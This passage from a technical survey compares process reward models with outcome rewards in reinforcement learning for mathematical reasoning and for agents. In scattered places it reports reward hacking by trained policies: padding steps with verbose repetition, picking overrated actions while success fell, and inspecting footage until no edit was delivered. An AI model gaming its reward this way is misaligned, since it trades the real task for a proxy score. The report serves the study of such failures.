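They also used the 72-billion-parameter PRM to rerank answers from R1 and QwQ-32B on three competition tests. With 64 samples per problem, the PRM scored exactly the same as majority voting in all six model-test pairs. Better selection could have raised the scores, since at least one of the 64 answers was right for 89–94% of problems. When each model reranked its own answers, it solved one or two more problems than majority voting in three of the six cases and tied in the rest. DeepSeek had conceded that PRMs rerank well, but this PRM did not improve on majority voting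 for DeepSeek's own R1.

Feng and colleagues never trained a policy on PRM scores, so their experiments cannot settle whether PRMs are necessary in training. They do point to a problem for any PRM that stays fixed, which is that the policy may become better than the PRM at finding errors. The PRM's scores would then be less useful for training.

### PRIME: step rewards learned from answer checks

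One solution is to keep training the PRM. An ordinary PRM would need new step labels for the policy's latest solutions. Cui and colleagues estimate that labeling steps by sampling completions takes about ten times as many solutions as sampling whole answers. Their method, PRIME, needs no step labels because it derives step rewards from a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

The reward model is itself a language model, π_φ. Its score for a solution y compares the probability it gives to the text with the probability under a frozen reference model:

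r(y) = β · log[ π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

β sets the scale. Training raises r for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, treating 1/(1 + e^(−r)) as the predicted chance that the answer is right. So far this is an ORM. But a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum over tokens:

r(y) = sum over t of β · log[ π_φ(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens) ]

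Each term serves as the reward for one token. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this way of getting a process reward model from an outcome reward model without step labels.

The terms have a natural meaning as process rewards. Let q_t be the sum of the first t terms. Because the probabilities that π_φ gives to all possible completions add up to 1,

q_t = β · log( average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's completions of the first t tokens )

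q_t is therefore a kind of average score of the finished solutions that could follow, with extra weight on the best ones. A token's reward is q_t − q_{t−1}, the change in this value, which is also how *AgentRM* (2025) presents it. This closely resembles the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues, with the reference model as the prover.

In the invented example below, β is 1 and each step counts as a single unit.

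| Step | Probability under π_φ | Probability under π_ref | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the equation | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.41 |
| 2. Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.39 |
| 3. Restates the result | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The total is −0.98, which means a 27% predicted chance of a right answer, and most of the penalty comes from step 2. The restatement scores zero because both models assign it the same probability.

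A PRM of this kind is trained on the same answer checks as the policy, with no separate labels for which steps are correct. It adds only an estimate, based on many solutions, of which parts of a text tend to separate right answers from wrong ones. That estimate may be poor. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticizes the method because the PRM is trained to score whole solutions but then used to score partial ones. Errors on individual tokens can cancel out in the total, so training may leave them uncorrected.

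In PRIME, the policy, the PRM and the reference model all start as copies of the same fine-tuned model. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks their answers. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy, then updates the PRM and the policy on the remaining solutions. To compute the policy's advantage, it adds the return from the PRM's token rewards to the result of the answer check.

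### PRIME's results

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 examples, then compared PRIME with the same reinforcement learning using only answer checks as the reward. For programming problems, the check was the share of test cases passed. The table shows accuracy after 240 training steps.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Answer check only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 66.2% | 73.2% | 78.2% |
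| OlympiadBench | 29.8% | 35.4% | 40.3% |
| Minerva Math | 32.7% | 36.4% | 39.3% |
| AMC | 30.1% | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| LeetCode | 21.7% | 28.3% | 31.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| Average | 28.8% | 38.1% | 41.0% |

PRIME scored at least as high as the baseline on every test, and its average lead was 2.9 points. The paper gives the baseline's average as 36.9%, which would make the lead 4.1 points, but that average does not match the seven individual scores. PRIME also learned faster, reaching the baseline's final reward on training problems in 40% of the training steps.

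Cui and colleagues report that updating the PRM during training was key to this success. They also found that a PRM copied from the starting policy worked better than one trained separately beforehand. For a PRM that keeps learning, a close match to the policy's current solutions may matter more than prior training.

### RL Tango: a verifier that learns alongside the policy

*RL Tango* (2025) also trains the policy and the PRM together, but its PRM is a verifier that writes out its judgment, marking each step of a solution as correct or incorrect and giving a verdict on the final answer. The verifier is trained without step labels. Its reward depends on whether its final verdict agrees with the answer check and whether its text follows the required format. Early in training most solutions are wrong, so a verifier could do well by rejecting every solution. The researchers prevented this by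 giving more weight to correct or incorrect solutions, whichever were rarer.

For a solution with K steps, each step earns the policy +1/K or −1/K. The algorithm turns these rewards into advantages as in *DeepSeekMath* and mixes them with the advantage from the answer check:

advantage = (1 − α) · (from answer check) + α · (from step rewards)

With GRPO, the weight on the step rewards, α, shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001. The step rewards guide early training, but the policy has little to gain from exploiting them later. This may be why it did not start writing solutions as a single step, unlike a policy trained with a similar formula in *ScalePRM*.

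The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the verifier started from the weaker general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. After 200 training steps, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 37.0% with GRPO on answer checks alone and 46.1% with the verifier. The gains were similar with two other algorithms, at 9.5 and 9.8 points. Three of the five tests are small, and the doubled accuracy the paper reports on the 2025 AIME amounts to three more problems out of 30. But accuracy also rose by 6.8 points on MATH500 and 7.0 on OlympiadBench, which have enough problems that gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

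The policy needed 60 steps to match what GRPO reached in 200. The verifier also had to be trained, with 40 warm-up steps and then one step for every three of the policy's, which brings the total to about 120 steps. Since the verifier must also write a judgment of every solution, the saving in computation is much smaller than the saving in policy steps.

The finished verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, far below the 73.5 of Alibaba's PRM of the same size. Yet the policy trained with it showed one of the largest gains over answer checks, which is further evidence that ProcessBench is a poor guide to a PRM's value in training.

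To test whether the verifier has to keep learning, the researchers used 1.5-billion-parameter models on a simple task, joining the last letters of a list of words. With a frozen verifier, the policy made no progress for 20 training steps. It improved once α had shrunk, but ended below the policy trained on answer checks alone. The policy did best when both models learned. However, the frozen verifier was an untrained model that often judged steps wrongly. The experiment therefore shows that bad step rewards can do harm even when the answer check has most of the weight, but not that a good PRM would have to be updated.

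### Letting the answer check decide when step scores count

Other methods keep the PRM fixed and limit its influence. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the PRM's step scores only when all eight of a policy's solutions to a problem are wrong, so the answer check gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If some solutions are right and others wrong, training uses the answer check alone. If all are right, training doesn't use the PRM.

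All-wrong groups are common. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed all its attempts at 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and at 39.9% after one pass of ordinary GRPO. On a harder set, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%. Short length limits may have caused some of these failures, since the small policy could write no more than 512 tokens.

The next table compares rewards for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter PRM provides the step scores, and the averages come from the paper's scores on six mathematics tests.

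| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, always on | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Step-by-step PRM credit, always on | 21.7% |
| Step-by-step PRM credit, only when all answers are wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

When the PRM is used matters much more than how its scores are calculated. The product of its scores ruined the policy when it was always applied, but did slightly better than GRPO when it was applied only to groups in which every answer was wrong.

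VeriGate beats ordinary GRPO by 3.0 points for this policy and by 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's headline figures of 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, which give great weight to tests where accuracy is low. VeriGate beats Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, by only 1.2 points.

It is also unclear how the PRM helped. In a separate experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained the small policy only on MATH problems where ordinary GRPO had left every attempt wrong. Average test accuracy was 24.7% with VeriGate and 14.9% with GRPO, but success on the training problems stayed close to zero with both, so the PRM did not teach the policy to solve them. Without results for the untrained policy, we cannot tell whether VeriGate improved the policy's general skills or only avoided damage that GRPO caused.

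VeriGate still credits each step with the sum of the PRM's scores from that step on. It then subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation to get the step's advantage. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the credits in a group makes no difference, but padding a solution with extra steps changes the credits unevenly. Suppose a group contains two wrong solutions whose steps all score 0.5, one with three steps and the other with six. The first step of the short solution gets an advantage of 0, and that of the long one gets +1.84. The policy could therefore learn to write longer wrong solutions, although VeriGate stops using the PRM for any problem as soon as one attempt succeeds.

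*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses another risk, that high step scores make a wrong solution look good. For each problem, its method, PROGRS, subtracts the mean PRM bonus of the wrong solutions from each wrong solution's bonus. If three wrong solutions have bonuses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, they become +0.3, 0 and −0.3. The bonuses still rank the wrong solutions against each other but cannot raise their average reward.

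A PRM can also be used to select which solutions to train on, without setting any reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) does this with a method called PROF, which filters out solutions where the step scores and the answer check disagree, such as a right answer reached through low-scoring steps. PROF consistently beat both GRPO on answer checks and a common blend that adds the average step score to the answer reward. The study also describes a policy that learned to raise its average step score by writing verbose, repetitive steps.

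### Accuracy, speed and soundness

Most of the accuracy gains in these studies could come from faster learning rather than higher final accuracy. PRIME and Tango each compare policies trained with and without process rewards after the same number of steps, 240 in PRIME and 200 in Tango. Neither study trained the policy that used answer checks alone until it stopped improving, so that policy might have caught up. In PRIME, the average accuracy of the policy trained with process rewards rose from 41.0% at step 240 to 43.9% at step 592. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for more than 10,000 steps. A method that only speeds up the first few hundred steps would make little difference to the result of a run that long.

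Faster training is valuable if it saves compute, but counting training steps ignores the compute used to run and update the PRM. *Beyond Correctness* makes a fairer comparison by adding up the compute for generating solutions, three times the compute of a forward pass for each solution used in training, and the compute for the PRM. PROF still gained more than GRPO with the same total compute, partly because filtering leaves fewer solutions to train on.

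Some methods may raise the level a policy can reach, because their reward models add information that the answer check lacks. PURE's mix of PRM and verifiable rewards drew on human step labels, and the judge in *ScalePRM* had learned from a larger model. PRIME and Tango have no such source of step labels, so faster learning is the more plausible explanation for their results, although Tango's verifier also adds the knowledge of a second pretrained model.

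Sounder reasoning is the benefit that answer checks are least able to provide. It is also the hardest to measure, because a policy trained on a PRM's scores will usually score well under that PRM. Agrawal and colleagues therefore scored the solutions with a second PRM, from *Math-Shepherd*. Training directly on the product of scores gave solutions that averaged 0.51 under the training PRM but only 0.03 under the second. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 under the training PRM and 0.14 under the second, which is good evidence that its policy exploited its PRM less. But fewer than 2% of the solutions had right answers, and the comparison did not include a policy trained on answer checks alone, so it provides little evidence about the reasoning behind right answers.

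*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tests whether step information helps without using a learned judge. Each of its logic problems has a reference solution, so a program can check how well the policy's steps match it. The main accuracy measure requires correct steps as well as a correct answer. Training on final answers alone made the policy worse than the pretrained model at abductive problems, where the task is to explain an observation. Giving the step match a weight of only 0.2 in the reward restored its performance. Step information can therefore help even when every answer can be checked, provided the information is accurate. Havrilla and colleagues found no such benefit from matching reference solutions in ordinary mathematics.

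### When there is no answer key

DeepSeek's objection to learned rewards applied to tasks with checkable answers. For general requests, where it had no such check, it used reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* describes reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge.

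Written proofs are one such task, because a proof has no short final answer to compare with a key. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released later in 2025, DeepSeek trained a verifier that checks a proof written in ordinary language for faults and scores it as a whole. That score became the reward for the prover, the model that writes the proofs. To keep the verifier ahead of the improving prover, DeepSeek used more computation to check proofs that were hard to judge, and trained the verifier on the results. The finished system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its verifier examines the reasoning, as a PRM does, but the policy receives a single reward for the whole proof.

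## Does the same pattern appear in agents that act over many turns?

The same pattern partly appears in agents, which are language models that act in software or a simulated world, observe the result and act again. Agents hack process rewards much as policies trained on mathematics do, and reward models that are equally good at reranking an agent's attempts can train very different policies. But on tasks with many turns, the few available comparisons show larger gains from training than from reranking, which is the opposite of the result in mathematics.

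### What a step is, and why the final reward is sparse

For an agent, a step is usually one turn. The model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a click, a tool call or a file edit, and the environment returns the result. A step in a mathematical solution only adds text, whereas an agent's action can change a web page or program in ways the policy can't predict or undo.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that an agent's actions are rarely just correct or incorrect. An agent that clicks the wrong button can often go back, and one posting a comment may first have to leave the page to log in. PRMs for agents therefore tend to score a step by the agent's chance of success after taking it, or by a judge's assessment of whether it helps.

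The reward at the end of the task is also sparser than in mathematics. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes coding tasks that take tens to hundreds of turns and end in a single pass or fail. A policy that gets each necessary decision right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake would complete 77% of tasks with five decisions but only 8% of tasks with fifty. At the 8% rate, just over half of all groups of eight attempts would contain no success and so give GRPO no learning signal.

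### One PRM for choosing actions and for training

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used the same PRM for both reranking and training the policy. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model playing ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. To label an action, Choudhury averaged the outcomes of all attempts in which the policy took that action in the same situation.

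For reranking, the policy proposed 16 actions at every turn and carried out the one with the highest PRM score. For training, the PRM ranked pairs of proposed actions, and the policy learned to prefer the higher-ranked one. Choudhury then trained a new PRM on the new policy's attempts and repeated the process. The table shows success rates on 134 unfamiliar games. Reranking for each trained policy uses the same PRM that was used to train it.

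| Policy | One action per turn | Best of 16 actions per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The first PRM added 3.0 points (4 games) by reranking and 9.0 points (12 games) by training. Reranking with the same PRM helped more after training, adding 10.4 points to the trained policy. In *Math-Shepherd*, by contrast, the PRM's lead over majority voting shrank after training. Choudhury did not train a policy on game outcomes alone, so the study does not show whether the PRM improved on the reward the game already provides.

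A second PRM learned from 10,000 demonstrations by a stronger policy instead of from outcomes. Using it to rerank up to 32 proposals per turn raised the untrained policy's success rate to only 69.0%, while one round of training with it raised the rate to 82.8%. The two PRMs' gains from reranking differed by about a point, but the second PRM's gain from training was twice the first's. Gadetsky and colleagues found a similar mismatch in mathematics.

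The training gain can change even when the PRM stays the same. Choudhury repeated the first round with the original PRM but took half the training situations from the stronger policy's attempts. Success peaked at 82% instead of 73.9%. Prompting the policy to try different strategies during training raised the peak to 84%. A reranking test of that PRM could not have predicted these differences.

### Process reward up, success down

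In one of Choudhury's runs, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the process reward kept rising. The PRM scored one action at a time, so the policy could not have raised its reward by adding up scores over extra turns, as can happen when a policy pads mathematical solutions with extra steps. It more likely learned to choose actions that the PRM overrated.

That PRM was trained on 10,000 attempts. Choudhury names too little data as one cause of hacking, along with drift away from the PRM's training data. In another run with 10,000 attempts, success dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Training became steady and success reached 82% when Choudhury blended in progress estimates based on 70,000 attempts by a reference policy.

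More data therefore seems to help, but the reference policy also added new information. The paper gives both 10,000 and 70,000 as the number of attempts behind its main results, which makes the effect of quantity alone hard to isolate. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would reveal hacking, but all their scores kept rising.

### Phones, simulated worlds and code

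In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) also found that training improved performance on long tasks more than reranking did. Their PRM learned from 52,000 phone interactions that people had labeled right or wrong. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the untrained policy succeeded 32.8% of the time. Using the PRM to choose among three proposed actions at each turn raised this to 37.9%, and using it to train the policy with PPO raised it to 40.5%. PPO with a single reward at the end reached 37.0%, which is four fewer tasks than PPO with the PRM completed.

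The order reversed on AndroidControl, where the policy only has to predict the next action, and reranking helped more than training. The untrained policy chose the right type of action 77.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% after training and 81.7% when the PRM picked from five proposals. But much of this reranking gain did not require a PRM. With three proposals, reranking by the policy's own probabilities gave the right type 80.8% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the PRM.

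The way agents are reranked may explain why training helped more than reranking on long tasks. In mathematics, best-of-N compares finished solutions, often a hundred or more. Choudhury's agent and the phone agent had to choose an action at every turn from at most 32 proposals, without seeing how each would turn out. These results therefore do not show that training would beat choosing among many completed attempts.

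Xi and colleagues reranked completed attempts in a simulated web shop, a grid world and a crafting game. Their PRM learns to predict both the chance of success after each action and how much the action changed that chance. It outperformed an ORM and a PRM trained only on the chance of success. It also did best of the three when they trained policies with PPO in the grid world and the crafting game, although they report those results only as curves. The PPO runs used just the PRM's score for the last step, so the runs tested how well it scores whole attempts.

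*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much sharper mismatch between reranking and training gains in coding agents. Its reward models are ORMs, which estimate the chance that a whole attempt to fix a software problem succeeded. Two early versions improved reranking by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but in reinforcement learning the first produced steady improvement and the second made training collapse.

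The second model had two weaknesses that reranking did not reveal. Across the whole set of attempts, it was 9.5 percentage points less likely to score a random success above a random failure, and its scores were about three times further from the true success rates.

The team's final reward model improved training when combined with software tests. A successful attempt received a reward of 1 plus the model's score, a finished but failed attempt received the score alone, and an unfinished one received the score minus 0.5. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, no failure could receive more than a success. The trained policy solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with 51.8% when the reward came only from tests. Training on the model's score alone gave faster early progress but a weaker final policy.

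A score that drifts over time can also be useful for ranking but unsuitable as a step reward. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a model that compares unfinished coding attempts stopped at the same turn. Across 500 attempts, the average score it gave rose from 0.431 at turn 10 to 0.852 at turn 100, although the final outcomes were the same. This drift does no harm when all the candidates have reached the same turn, but training on the raw scores would reward an agent for continuing.

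### When process rewards stop an agent from finishing

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. They compared process rewards with training on outcomes alone, but did not test reranking. The agent trained on four kinds of task: selecting shots, ordering them, setting where each clip starts and ends, and adding sound and transitions. Before training, it averaged 87 turns on the last task, called Fine Cut, and 15 to 22 on the others.

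Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, scored every turn. The advantage for turn t was

outcome advantage + λ · (r_t − average score at turn t) / standard deviation at turn t

The average and standard deviation come from attempts at the same task, so a general drift in scores from turn to turn cancels out. A turn receives no process rewards from later turns. In one run, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates, then fell to zero by update 30.

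The table shows results on 81 tasks from unseen films. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an attempt was cut off if it exhausted its budget.

| Reward | Attempts cut off | Tool calls per attempt | Average score, three shorter task types | Fine Cut score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 1.5% | 61.4 | 0.388 | 0.152 |
| Outcome only | 0.3% | 52.2 | 0.559 | 0.201 |
| Outcome + process, fixed weight | 44.1% | 165.8 | about 0.41 | 0.239 |
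| Outcome + process, decayed weight | 6.2% | 99.5 | 0.568 | 0.293 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The judge gave higher scores to careful inspection of the footage, and the policy kept inspecting until it had no budget left to deliver an edit. Reducing the weight to zero removed most of this problem, and the policy retained some of what it had learned early in training. The final policy still looked at about 130 frames per attempt, compared with 84 for the policy trained on outcomes alone.

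Hand-written process rewards can cause the same problem. In *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), an agent rewarded for any tool call searched on nearly every question, whether or not it needed to. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent trained on a weighted sum of correctness and four measures of good behavior. From around step 1,302, its behavior scores kept rising while its accuracy fell.

On the three shorter task types, the decayed process reward made almost no difference to the average score. On Fine Cut, it beat outcome-only training by 0.092, or 45%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long attempts mix good and bad turns, which can't be separated using a single final reward. In the untrained policy's Fine Cut attempts, the judge rated 17% of turns as helpful and 36% as harmful. On the other tasks, it rated at least 43% as helpful and no more than 12% as harmful.

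This explanation is plausible, but the judge that rated the turns also supplied the process reward. A related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the entire Fine Cut score, so the two models may share preferences that inflate the gain. Fine Cut also had only 26 test tasks, and the researchers chose when to lower the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong.

### Strict and lenient judges of clicks

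*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang et al., 2026) trains agents to use websites. The policy first browses live sites and records the situations it reaches. For each situation, it then proposes several clicks or typed inputs but does not execute them, and a PRM accepts or rejects each one using a screenshot with the target marked. GRPO compares each proposal only with others for the same situation, so the policy gains nothing by prolonging a task.

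To compare rewards, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy only on situations from successful attempts. The rule-based reward checked whether the policy's proposed action matched the one taken in the successful attempt, so it penalised valid alternatives.

| Reward | Success on WebVoyager |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 27.5% |
| Rule-based | 34.7% |
| PRM: Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.6% |
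| PRM: GPT-5-mini | 36.8% |

As judges, GPT-5-mini accepted about half of the proposals and Qwen3-VL-4B accepted more than 70%, but the policies trained with them were about equally good. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a judge's overall strictness matters little as long as it accepts some proposals and rejects others.

The PRMs' lead over the rule was small. Success rose to 42.4% when training also used situations from failed attempts, where the rule has no reference action to match. Learning from more situations therefore seems to have mattered more than judging the same situations better. The gain did not carry over to Online Mind2Web, another web benchmark, where the full method scored 28.8% and the rule-based one 29.9%.

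He and colleagues argue that a PRM's mistakes do less harm in training than in best-of-N, because training averages over many judgments, while a reranker's mistake immediately becomes the agent's next action. However, they did not test reranking, and averaging removes only random errors, not consistent ones that a policy can exploit. The collapse in the coding study shows that a reward model can be too inaccurate for training even when its reranking gain looks normal.

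### Whether long tasks need process rewards

Process rewards should help most on long tasks, but outcome rewards can also work well there. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) attributes many failures of outcome-only training to too little variation in outcomes among the attempts and too much drift in the policy. With a method designed to fix both problems, a 14-billion-parameter policy trained on only 90 tasks reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a test of agents that operate everyday apps.

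*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) argues the opposite, citing RLAnything, an earlier system that consistently beat outcome-only training on computer-use, text-game and coding tasks. OpenClaw-RL's reward for a turn is the outcome plus the average of several PRM judgments of that turn. Such comparisons depend on how well the outcome-only baseline explores, since the PRM may be making up for a shortage of successful attempts, which broader sampling could also fix.
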